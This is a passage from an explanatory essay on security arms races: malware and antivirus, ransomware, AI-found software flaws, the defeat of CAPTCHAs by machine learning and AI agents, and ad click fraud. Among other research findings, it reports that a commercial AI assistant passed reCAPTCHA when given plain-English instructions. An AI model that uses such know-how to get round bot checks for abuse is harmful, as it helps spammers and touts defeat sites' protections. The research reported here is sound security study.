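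In the same call, Allchin conceded that Vista was not perfect and that increasingly sophisticated hackers would break its security, according to Virus Bulletin's *Vista safe without AV, says Allchin* (2006). BetaNews, which broke the story, stressed in *Vista, Antivirus* (2006) that he had never advised anyone to go without protection. He soon wrote on Microsoft's Vista blog that people had extrapolated from one specific situation. Infopackets' *Shocking Statement* treated the post as a retraction of a grandiose claim, but by then he had also said that most users would use some form of antivirus, as WeLiveSecurity (2006) noted.

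It would be unfair to count Allchin's remark as a failed forecast that malware would end, because he was describing a computer on which a child could install almost nothing, and such a computer is much safer. His general confidence in Vista also had some basis. When Microsoft patched the flaw that the Conficker worm later exploited in late 2008, it rated the flaw critical on Windows XP but one step less serious on Vista, where an attacker would normally have needed a valid login.

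The second, gloomier claim came in early May 2014, when Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus "is dead". *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014) also quotes his next sentence, that Symantec didn't think of antivirus "as a moneymaker in any way". Antivirus still brought in more than 40 per cent of the company's revenue, but that revenue was shrinking, and Symantec was about to launch two premium services for spotting intruders who had already got in. Dye later explained that he had meant antivirus alone was no longer enough.

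He estimated that traditional methods caught a little over 45 per cent of attacks, which PBS reported as about 55 per cent getting through. PBS also cited RedSocks, a Dutch malware-detection company, which found that antivirus programs missed just over a quarter of malicious files in early 2014. The two estimates differ widely, and both came from firms selling newer products. In *Is Antivirus Dead?*, the security writer Schneier (2014) thought antivirus would still stop the random, unsophisticated attacks that make up the internet's "background radiation", but not malware designed to evade it.

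Ted Schlein, who had helped create Symantec's first antivirus products, told Hackett that "someday" nobody would need antivirus, but he gave no date. Twelve years later, Microsoft includes antivirus software in every copy of Windows.

By the time of Dye's remark, newer companies were offering machine learning as the replacement. They trained a model on huge numbers of harmful and harmless files so that it would recognise malware nobody had seen before. The idea was older than the advertising suggested, since Kephart and colleagues had made much the same claim for a neural network in 1997. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reported that they had studied Cylance, one of the leading products of this kind, and found a general way past it. The bypass worked on nearly 90 per cent of the 384 malicious files they tried, most of which Cylance had previously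 caught. Cylance denied that the bypass was universal and released a fix.

### How some kinds of malware died out

Several particular kinds of malware did almost disappear, usually because somebody changed the system they lived on.

Until 1992, viruses that infected program files were about as common as boot-sector viruses, which hide in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. File viruses then declined sharply, which Kephart and colleagues attributed to an accidental effect of Windows 3.1. It crashed so readily on a machine with a file virus that users had to get rid of the virus, perhaps by wiping the disk, even if they never found out it was there. Boot-sector viruses could coexist with Windows 3.1 and flourished until Windows 95, which warned users of most changes to the boot sector and stopped most of these viruses from spreading.

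By then virus writers had found macros, the small scripts that run inside documents. The first macro virus in general circulation, Concept, infected its first Word file in late 1995. Two years later it was the most common virus in the world, because office workers exchange documents far more often than programs.

Network worms like Slammer were at their worst between 2001 and 2004. They spread through unsolicited connections to other computers, and in August 2004 Microsoft released a Windows XP update that turned on a firewall to block such connections. Home routers had much the same effect, and automatic updates fixed many of the flaws that worms used. Big outbreaks became rare, but worms continued to spread. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm reached about 150 countries through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, infecting machines whose owners had not installed the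 patch.

Attacks on Flash, Adobe's plug-in for showing video and games in a web browser, faded because hardly anyone still used it. Criminals had liked Flash because nearly every computer had it and researchers kept finding new flaws in it. Adobe patched it for years without making it safe. Browser makers began to require a click before Flash would run, and websites moved to video that browsers could play without a plug-in. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020 and blocked its content from running a few weeks later.

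In these cases the fix resembled separation by construction more than detection. It kept working, but it blocked only one route of attack. Criminals who had used Flash could still send malicious documents, exploit flaws in other software, and trick people into giving away their passwords.

### Where the attackers went

WannaCry was also ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. Ransomware is a better business than selling pills by email because the attackers need no merchandise and the victims already value their files. The attackers also ask for cryptocurrency, so they don't need the banks that were the spammers' weak point.

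Victims with good backups can refuse to pay for their files, so gangs also began to copy the data and threaten to publish it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces the group CL0P through five such campaigns. Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, estimates that close to a quarter of victims paid in the first campaign, in early 2021, and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars. Later campaigns brought poorer returns as victims came to doubt that paying for silence was worth it.

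Gangs have since changed their methods again. In *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), Coveware warns senior partners at law firms in an open letter that several groups are studying their online profiles, then emailing and telephoning them. The groups talk lawyers into handing over access instead of breaking through firewalls or exploiting software flaws. Coveware forecasts that most of the hundred largest American law firms will have suffered by the time the campaign ends, and it admits to using fear to make the point. A criminal who signs in with a stolen password looks like an employee, and there may be no malicious program for a scanner to catch.

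The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed ransomware attacks in the third quarter of 2026, a record for any quarter (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). The security company NCC, which keeps its own count, found 1,073 victims in August alone (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*). Check Point, another security company, also found a record number of victims, with the ten busiest gangs responsible for less than half of the activity, an unusually small share. Several large organisations had refused major demands (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*).

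These counts can mislead because most trackers rely on the websites where gangs name their victims, and gangs mainly name the ones who haven't paid. If more victims refuse to pay, the count can rise even while the gangs' income falls. Still, gangs claimed more than two thousand attacks in three months, which is far from containment.

### Will AI favour defenders or attackers?

Much malware gets in through a flaw in legitimate software, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such flaws. Mozilla first used one Anthropic model to find and fix 22 security flaws in its Firefox browser. It then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more in a single release in April 2026.

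Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* made a confident forecast: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix.) Mozilla argued that attackers have had the advantage until now because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. An attacker could justify spending months of skilled work on a single flaw that no automated tool would find. Once machines can find such flaws easily, the maker can find them too. Mozilla had seen only flaws that an elite human researcher could have found, and it concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find every one.

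Cohen's theorem is no obstacle here, because Mozilla has to examine one program, not every possible program. But that program changes with each release, and Mozilla concedes that code written with AI may become too complicated for people to understand. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

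Other people expect attackers to gain more, at least for now. The AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) collected at least 25 names for the coming flood of flaws, from "vulnpocalypse" to "patchmageddon". Another was "tsunami", from a deputy security chief at Anthropic, who reportedly warned in November that it would arrive within a few months and that there was too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then an official at the American cybersecurity agency, had objected to such names in August because they make the problem sound unsolvable.

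Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'* that the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The records don't show which flaws AI found, though an analyst at VulnCheck, a company that tracks them, thinks AI found most of the ones he sees. Anthropic's programme accounted for only 442 of the published flaws by 9 November, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. The total has also grown because more organisations are now allowed to register flaws, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard.

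A published flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it. Lichtenberg cites a recount in which the number of flaws needing urgent repair had not grown much. But Cornelißen reports VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. If that share applied to the whole of both years, attackers would exploit roughly 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws of 2026, compared with about 670 for 2025. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and the 2026 figure could still change because attacks may come months after a flaw is published.

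Attackers have also become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Defenders also have far more patches to install. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in its June batch, 622 in July and 974 in September, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Patches can also do damage. In November, without any attacker involved, a bug from a July update took Microsoft 365 down for almost a day.

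Faster attacks mostly hurt organizations that are slow to install repairs. If attackers can exploit a flaw ten days after it becomes public, a browser that updates itself within two days is safe, but a hospital that needs sixty days to test and install the repair is exposed for fifty. If AI cuts the attackers' ten days to three, the browser's users are still safe, but the hospital is exposed for a week longer.

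Mozilla's forecast is therefore most plausible for software that, like Mozilla's, has a skilled team and automatic updates. Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, is a harder case because volunteers and employees of many companies share the work of checking each repair. In September its maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Two months later Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, passed on a colleague's report that repairs in one part of the system were arriving faster than new flaws. He thought most other parts had not reached that point, but that the situation might be starting to improve.

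Mozilla gave no date by which zero-days would be gone, so nobody can yet show that its forecast is wrong. The forecast also covers only software flaws, and the gangs that phone law firm partners don't need to exploit those.

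## Why did CAPTCHAs stop telling people from machines?

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that make a website's visitors type wavy letters or pick out pictures of traffic lights. They failed because programs learned to read and recognise objects well enough to solve the puzzles about as well as people. That progress came mostly from research that had nothing to do with website security, whereas malware survived because criminals kept rewriting it.

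### A test with two good outcomes

In November 1999 the website Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used the poll to show why websites needed a way to keep programs out. Yahoo was already using one of their designs to stop programs from opening free email accounts in bulk. They defined a CAPTCHA as a program that sets and marks a test that most people can pass but current programs can't.

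The formal definition of a CAPTCHA uses three numbers. At least a share α of people must pass with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must be usable to solve a hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no existing program solves the problem and AI researchers agree it is difficult. Cryptographers reason similarly when they trust a code because nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers. The test's design also had to be public, so that an attacker would have to solve the problem rather than discover a secret.

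They called the result a win-win situation. Either nobody breaks the test and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and has solved a useful AI problem.

They did not forecast that the test would last. They wrote that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually, and that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik already had a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80 per cent of the time. (Mori and Malik's own page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, gives 92 per cent.) But websites could switch to a new problem when the old one was solved, and a new program can't undo the protection a test gave before the program existed. Websites could also repeat the test. If people pass 90 per cent of the time and a program 10 per cent, requiring two passes in a row lowers those figures to 81 and 1 per cent.

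Repeating the test helps tell people from a program only while people pass it more often than the program does. In their formula, the number of rounds needed grows roughly as 1/(β − η)², where β is the success rate of people and η that of the program. Suppose the program improves from 10 per cent to 85 per cent while people stay at 90. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.05, and the website needs about 256 times as many rounds.

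### How programs learned to read the letters

A program reading a distorted word has to find where each letter begins and ends, which researchers call segmentation, and then recognise the letter. Chellapilla and Simard found in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* that most tests on the market relied purely on recognition and that machine learning could easily break them. A year later, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) reported in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* that computers identified single distorted characters as well as or better than people did.

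Segmentation was still difficult for computers, so designers crowded the letters together and drew lines through them. This also made the words harder for people to read. In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005), the same Microsoft team described a "co-evolutionary arms race" in which genuine users struggled more while attackers improved.

In 2011 Elie Bursztein and two colleagues at Stanford tried one program on the text puzzles of 15 popular websites and broke 13 of them. They counted a puzzle as broken if the program solved at least 1 per cent of attempts, because a program can easily keep trying. The program did not break Google's own puzzle or reCAPTCHA, a widely used service Google had bought.

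Two years later, Google's own researchers beat reCAPTCHA's text as a side project. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network built to read house numbers in street photographs, so that Google Maps could place addresses correctly. It read close to 100 million of them about as accurately as human operators. To see how well the method worked on other text, the researchers trained a similar network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzle, and it transcribed 99.8 per cent correctly.

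Few attackers could have matched this at the time, since the network learned from millions of CAPTCHA images. Goodfellow and colleagues also maintained that reCAPTCHA as a whole still worked, because it had begun to use other evidence about each visitor. But they conceded that distorted text alone was now a much less useful test.

The win-win argument held up fairly well, since Google did solve a useful problem, but the CAPTCHA contributed little to the solution. Google developed its method to improve its maps, and the same method also broke the CAPTCHA. People looking for an address benefited, and websites that relied on distorted text lost a defence.

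### A thousand answers for a dollar

The argument also left out a third possibility, that attackers would pay people to take the test. By 2006 advertisements for this work were appearing online, and a market soon developed. To study it for *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues sent puzzles from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA to eight solving services over about five months, and signed up as workers at two of the job sites behind these services.

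The CAPTCHA-solving services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand answers. The typical answer took 14 seconds, and most services got 86 to 89 per cent right. Workers earned as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, but by 2010 some earned only 50 cents. One service tried to keep out Western customers by asking them to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic.

New kinds of puzzle helped only briefly. In December 2009 Microsoft began testing visitors to one of its sites by asking them to tell cats from dogs. Less than six weeks later a service was offering to have workers solve these tests for $4 per thousand, although the workers got fewer than half right.

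Software could not yet compete with these workers. Motoyama and colleagues considered a $10,000 program that solved 30 per cent of one kind of puzzle. At 50 cents per thousand, the same money would buy 20 million correct answers from people, and the website would probably change its puzzle before the program had produced that many. In spam and malware, the attacker produces new variants and the defender has to recognise them. With CAPTCHAs, the defender produced the new variants and the attacker had to solve them. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a conscientious defender had "largely won the war" against software, unless there was a technological breakthrough. That was a sound reading of the market in 2010, but the breakthrough came within three years.

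Spammers could get past CAPTCHAs for a small fee by paying people to solve them. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, each new email account cost a spammer a tenth of a cent. A spammer who earned roughly $0.00001 per message, as the Storm botnet did, had to send about 100 messages from the account to recover that fee. If the email provider closed the account sooner, the spammer would lose money.

People disagreed about whether such a small fee helped. Princeton's CITP, in *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, put the fee at $0.002 and thought only data could settle the question. Krebs on Security (2012) called CAPTCHAs ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. The answer probably depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A spam comment on an obscure blog may be worth less than a tenth of a cent, but that is little to pay for a Gmail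 account. Google added text-message checks for suspicious sign-ups, and Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand, had become hard to buy at any price.

### Pictures, and then agents

As letter puzzles became less effective, websites turned to pictures, sliding puzzle pieces and checkboxes. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve a total of 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then in use, and compared their results with those of the best published attacks.

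| Puzzle | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The comparison is a little unfair to people. Searles and colleagues took the programs' scores from separate studies, some of which used older puzzles. For distorted text, they measured people's accuracy by whether participants agreed with each other, and agreement rose by about 20 percentage points when answers that differed only in capitalization counted as the same. Even so, there is no evidence in the table that a website could admit most people and still keep these programs out.

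The puzzles also drove people away. In a follow-up study, 30 per cent of those who began a paid task containing CAPTCHAs gave up. Some would have done so anyway, but people who were given the puzzles while creating an account were more than twice as likely to give up as those who had simply agreed to solve them.

In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer adapted a freely available image-recognition model to solve Google's picture puzzles. Earlier programs had passed 68 to 71 per cent of the time, but theirs always eventually passed. It needed 2.7 puzzles on average, compared with 3.5 for a human tester under the same conditions, though that difference could be due to chance.

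These programs were built for the job, whereas an AI agent is a general model that operates a browser for someone. In May 2025 the best agents trailed people by 53.3 percentage points on the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, some similar to the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8 per cent, GPT-5.4 70 per cent and the weakest model 9.4 per cent. Four of the eight read every distorted word correctly, but the best score for clicking icons in the right order was 55.5 per cent. These scores all come from clean pages. The agents did worse on cluttered ones, and worse again when the test also checked whether their clicks and drags made sense. Their developers have since released stronger models.

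An attacker doesn't need a leading model, though. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, used free models on an ordinary laptop and passed 92.6 per cent of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. The models solved only about half of the individual puzzles, but a visitor who fails one usually gets another. If one success in four independent tries is enough, a program that is right half the time passes 94 per cent of the time. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also passed reCAPTCHA by giving a commercial AI assistant instructions in plain English, without writing code.

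### A gap that was bound to close

Spammers and virus writers had to study each new defence to get round it, but CAPTCHAs would have failed even if no attacker had studied them. They depended on computers staying worse than people at some task, and AI researchers were trying to make computers better at such tasks. Designers could make the puzzles harder for a while, but people's eyesight and patience stayed the same, so eventually harder puzzles kept out more people than programs.

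Von Ahn and his co-authors had suggested switching to a new problem, but this only delayed the point at which programs could pass the test. The choice of problems was also limited, because a computer has to produce each puzzle and know the answer. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues named ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as a promising candidate. People scored 80 per cent on it and the best programs 31 per cent. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on a version of ARC, and 87.5 per cent when it used far more computing power.

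Predicting when each gap would close was much harder. Distorted text was useful for about a decade and pictures for perhaps another, which is a respectable length of time for an inexpensive defence. A forecaster in 2003 could reasonably have expected CAPTCHAs to work for years and then fail, and their inventors came close to saying so.

### What replaced the puzzles

Google's main replacement, reCAPTCHA v3, shows visitors no puzzle and instead scores them from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human), based on how they use the site. Site owners decide what score to accept. Such systems work best on people they have already tracked, which is bad for privacy. When Plesner and colleagues gave their program a real person's cookies and browsing history, the older reCAPTCHA v2 gave it an average of 2.7 puzzles instead of 8.4. Someone who deletes cookies or has just bought a computer can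 look like a machine.

Many sites give these people the picture puzzles instead of locking them out. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link, because the visitors scored as least trustworthy get a test that free software can pass.

With device attestation, the maker of a phone or computer vouches for it. Apple introduced one version, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. Apple confirms that the device is genuine, and another company then issues a signed token for the website. The website learns that the visitor is using a real Apple device but not whose it is, and Apple doesn't learn which website requested the token. This protects privacy better than tracking does, but it favours people with recent devices from approved makers. Google proposed something similar for web browsers in 2023 and dropped it within months, after critics objected that websites could use it to shut out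 any browser or operating system that the large companies had not approved. Attestation also doesn't identify who is using the device, so a criminal can pass by using many real phones.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give every living person exactly one credential. The best known is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A metal sphere photographs a person's eyes, turns the pattern of the irises into a code, and checks that nobody has already registered with it. The person can later prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing which one. Better AI doesn't directly weaken this defence, because it depends on people's bodies rather than their abilities. But people have to hand over a biometric measurement that they can never change. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data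 in 2024. People who live far from a scanner can't join, and schemes that use passports instead exclude anyone without one. People can also sell or lend their credentials, much as workers sold CAPTCHA answers.

AI agents have also made it less useful to know whether a visitor is a person. Many people now want software to fill in forms and buy things for them, and *Open CaptchaWorld* argues that agents must learn to solve CAPTCHAs before they are practical to use on the open web. So developers have a legitimate reason to build the CAPTCHA-solving software that attackers want. A ticket seller may be happy for a fan's AI agent to buy two seats but want to stop a tout from buying five hundred, whether the tout uses a program or hires people. Even a perfect CAPTCHA wouldn't help the seller do this, because it would block the fan's agent and let the tout's workers through.

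Some agents now identify themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, so a website can check which company operates the agent. The signature doesn't show whether the person behind the request is honest, and neither do the sender checks for email. A ticket seller still has to limit how many seats each customer can buy, which requires some way to tell customers apart.

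## Why has advertising fraud survived its announced defeats?

Advertisers pay websites for human attention, so sites that carry advertising have another reason to tell people from programs. Advertising fraud means collecting that money for views and clicks that no potential customer made. Since 2004, people in the business have predicted that fraud would wreck online advertising and have also claimed to be beating it. These statements are hard to assess because the industry has never agreed on how to count fraud.

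### Who gets paid for a false click

Advertisers mostly buy online space in one of two ways. With pay-per-view, they pay a set price per thousand appearances of an ad, called impressions. With pay-per-click, they pay only when somebody clicks. Google sold its search ads by the view from 2000 and switched to clicks in February 2002. A year later it launched AdSense, which lets other website owners show Google's ads for a share of the money.

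*The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, which the computer scientist Alexander Tuzhilin wrote for a 2006 court case, describes who gains from false clicks. In one example, an accounting firm will pay up to $10 a click when people search for "tax return", and up to $100 a day in total. At that price, a rival can use up the firm's daily budget with ten clicks. The firm's ad then disappears until the next day, while the rival's ad moves up the page and may cost less because there is one fewer bidder. Site owners in Google's AdSense program have a simpler motive, since they earn money from every click on the ads they show. Tuzhilin thought dishonest site owners were the more serious problem for Google.

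Google also took a share of every false click it failed to reject, which Tuzhilin called an inherent conflict of interest. Until March 2005, if somebody double-clicked an ad out of habit, Google charged the advertiser twice. Tuzhilin could not see why Google had taken so long to change this, though he noted the change cost it a "noticeable" amount of revenue. He found that engineers set the filters with almost no input from the business side, and he argued that Google would lose far more if advertisers stopped trusting it. That risk gave Google good reason to keep fraud low enough for advertisers to stay, but not necessarily to remove all of it.

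### Would the market correct it?

In late 2004 Google's finance chief, George Reyes, told investors that "something has to be done about this really, really quickly", because click fraud could threaten the company's business model. Search Engine Watch's *Google CFO Say Clickfraud Needs Fast Fix* reported that he offered no solution. Search Engine Journal's *Click Fraud* reported that, around the same time, an auditing firm estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of clicks on search ads were fraudulent. The threat did not materialise, and Google's advertising revenue has since grown from about $3 billion a year to well over $200 billion.

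At Stanford in March 2006, somebody asked Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, whether click fraud had an economic solution. He said that if Google did nothing about it, advertisers would notice that clicks had become less valuable and would bid less for them. He called the system "self-correcting" and said the perfect economic solution was "to let it happen".

Bloggers took this as Google's policy. Ghosemajumder (2006), in *"Let click fraud happen"?*, replied for Google that Schmidt was answering a hypothetical question. Schmidt had gone on to call click fraud "a bad thing" that Google tries to detect and eliminate. So he was not forecasting that Google could safely ignore the problem. A small example can still test his economic argument.

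Suppose one real click in twenty leads to a sale worth $20 to the advertiser. A real click is then worth $1, and competition among advertisers pushes the price up to that. An honest site supplies 800 real clicks, and a fraudster's site adds 200 false ones that look the same. The table leaves out Google's share.

| | Price per click | Advertisers pay | Advertisers get | Honest site earns | Fraudster earns |
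|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fraud | $1.00 | $800 | $800 | $800 | $0 |
| Fraud, before bids fall | $1.00 | $1,000 | $800 | $800 | $200 |
| Fraud, after bids fall | $0.80 | $800 | $800 | $640 | $160 |

Schmidt was right about advertisers as a group. Once their bids fall, they again pay $800 for 800 real clicks. Google doesn't lose either, because it takes its share of the same $800. The honest site loses $160, which the fraudster gains. Lower bids also don't stop the fraudster from adding clicks. With 800 false clicks, the price would fall to 50 cents and the honest site would earn only $400.

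Even for advertisers, the correction works only if they can tell that their clicks are worth less. In Internet News' *Click Fraud And Google's Context* (2006), a campaigner involved in a lawsuit against Google and Yahoo said that many can't. A very interested customer may click on a car dealer's ad yet do nothing on the site to show that interest. The campaigner added that advertisers already paying the minimum bid can't easily go lower. The correction also fails when a rival targets one advertiser. If half of that advertiser's clicks are false, it should bid 50 cents while its competitors bid 80, and its ad will move down the page, as the rival intended.

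### A click that nobody can define

Tuzhilin wrote his report because of Lane's Gifts v. Google, a class action in Arkansas over charges for false clicks. Google and the plaintiffs agreed to settle for $90 million, on terms that let an independent expert examine Google's system, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*. Lawyers who objected said the sum would cover only 0.5 per cent of the damages. That would put the damages at $18 billion, more than all the revenue Google had ever taken in, according to a court document Cutts quotes in *Independent report on invalid clicks released*.

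Tuzhilin found that nobody could settle such a dispute by counting. Google called a click invalid if somebody made it artificially, with no chance of buying anything, so the definition depended on intent. A shopper who goes back and clicks an ad again after ten seconds may be taking a serious second look, but a second click after a quarter of a second is invalid because the shopper has had no time to reconsider. Tuzhilin asked whether to draw the line at half a second, one second or 1.1 seconds. In harder cases, Google would have to know what the person was thinking.

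False clicks are harder to measure than spam or viruses. The person who receives an email can usually say whether it is spam, and an expert can take a suspected virus apart and see what it does. But the record of a false click may be identical to that of a real one, so Google didn't know how many false clicks it was missing and could not calculate its error rate.

Google looked for click fraud using rules and unusual patterns, such as someone clicking an ad 100 times a week when four was normal. Tuzhilin thought Google could not publish these rules without helping fraudsters get round them, but if it kept them secret, advertisers couldn't check their bills. He called this the "Fundamental Problem" of pay-per-click advertising.

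Tuzhilin's evidence that the filters worked was therefore indirect. Only 2 or 3 per cent of the invalid clicks that one new filter caught had got past the existing filters. That is encouraging, but all the filters could have been missing the same kinds of fraud. Complaints from advertisers had risen sharply since late 2004, while refunds had hardly changed. The filters might have improved, Google might have become less generous with refunds, or advertisers might have become more suspicious. After watching the investigators work, Tuzhilin ruled out the possibility that Google had become less generous.

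He concluded that Google's efforts were "reasonable" and that it had the problem "under control" by the end of 2005, though he admitted no hard data could prove this. He also reported that Google's own team regarded click fraud as an arms race. Schmidt made a similar claim in August 2006, but only about fraud that Google could detect. According to Bryant (2006), in *Google to Eventually Disclose More Click Fraud Data*, he said Google believed it had click fraud under control "to the degree that our systems can detect it."

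In the abstract for a talk, *Anecdotes from the Front Line*, the Google engineer Gharachorloo called the "lack of clear evaluation metric" by far the biggest challenge in click-fraud research. Google's current help page, *Invalid clicks*, still defines invalid clicks as those that "don't represent a genuine interest in your business". Advertisers can now see more about the clicks Google rejects. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026), the analyst Mike Ryan used a fairly new Google figure to compare more than 550 million shopping clicks from late 2025. He found the highest share of invalid clicks on Google's Display Network of outside sites, though that figure, too, covers only the clicks Google detected as invalid.

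### Forged addresses

Pay-per-view ads now usually go through an automatic auction:

1. Somebody opens a web page, and the site's owner offers the empty ad space to an exchange through a selling platform.
2. The exchange asks buying platforms, which act for advertisers, to bid. It tells them which site the space is on and something about the visitor.
3. The winning advertiser's ad appears on the page.
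4. The advertiser pays, and the companies in between keep a share.

Companies may resell the same advertising space several times, and each can earn money from the sale whether the visitor is a person or a program, unless somebody cancels the payment.

A fraudster can make cheap space look valuable by lying about the site in step 2, which the industry calls domain spoofing. In September 2017 the Financial Times found 25 exchanges offering space falsely labelled as FT.com. Digiday's *The FT warns advertisers after discovering high levels of domain spoofing* reported that the fake space was worth about £1 million a month. Fraudsters offered as much fake FT video space in a day as the newspaper had in a month, although the newspaper didn't sell video ads through automatic auctions.

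The industry had just introduced a remedy called ads.txt. A site's owner publishes a file at a fixed address on the site, listing the exchanges allowed to sell its ad space and the owner's account number with each. A buying platform offered space on FT.com can look up the FT's file and refuse any seller not listed. Like the sender checks for email, this is separation by construction against one lie, a seller's false claim to be authorized to sell a site's space. It works only if buyers and exchanges enforce it.

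At the end of October the FT spent $500 trying to buy fake FT.com ad space and found that 24 of the 25 exchanges had stopped selling it, according to Digiday's *The Financial Times got 24 ad exchanges to stop spoofing its site*. The newspaper had also written to the exchanges and promised to check on them, so the change can't be credited to ads.txt alone. Digiday's *Study* reported that in December a group of 16 publishers, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, found that advertisers were still spending $3.5 million a day on fake video ad space sold under the publishers' names.

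Fraudsters could also get past ads.txt without forging anything. An account number belongs to a company rather than a single site, so a sports publisher can use the same one for its football and basketball sites. The publisher, or a middleman, can also let an unrelated site use the number for a share of the income. That site then lists the number in its own ads.txt file and passes the basic checks. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, found nearly 80,000 cases of shared numbers, though many may have been legitimate. They confirmed that well-known misinformation sites were using 297 shared accounts across 38 exchanges. Ads from 55 reputable brands, including Microsoft and Nike, appeared on such sites, and the brands that replied to the researchers were generally unaware of it.

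### A "winnable" war

The best-known announcements of progress came from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, and White Ops, a company that detects bots. In 2017 they forecast that advertisers worldwide would lose $6.5 billion to bots that year, down from $7.2 billion in 2016. AdExchanger's *ANA/White Ops* (2017) reports that Michael Tiffany, who ran White Ops, called this "the first macro sign that the war is winnable", but added that the war was far from won.

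Two years later, ANA (2019) forecast losses of $5.8 billion, and its chief executive, Bob Liodice, said that the decrease "suggests that the war on fraud is winnable". Spending on digital ads had risen by about 25 per cent since 2017, so the expected loss per dollar spent had fallen by roughly 29 per cent. The ANA was making a fairly careful claim that fraud was being contained. Bots still accounted for 20 to 35 per cent of impressions before filtering, but for the first time the industry expected to block or refund more fraud than it paid for. The ANA estimated that losses would have reached $14 billion without those defences.

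The ANA gave some of the credit to ads.txt. Duggan (2019) reported in *The War on Ad Fraud Is Winnable* that the rate of sophisticated fraud was 2.2 times as high on domains that ads.txt didn't authorise, although honest sites may also have been quicker to adopt it. The ANA also credited Certified Against Fraud, a certification scheme run by an industry body, the Trustworthy Accountability Group. Members have to filter bots out of the traffic they handle, and the ANA thought the scheme had helped drive many sellers of bot traffic out of business or underground.

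The sample probably had less fraud than the market as a whole. It consisted of 50 ANA members, and 90 per cent of participants already used a fraud verification service. White Ops measured their traffic in August and September 2018, but Tiffany had explained in 2017 that bot traffic gets worse around November and December, when advertisers want more space than honest sites can supply. Some fraud had also moved to newer formats such as internet-connected television, where Duggan noted it was growing.

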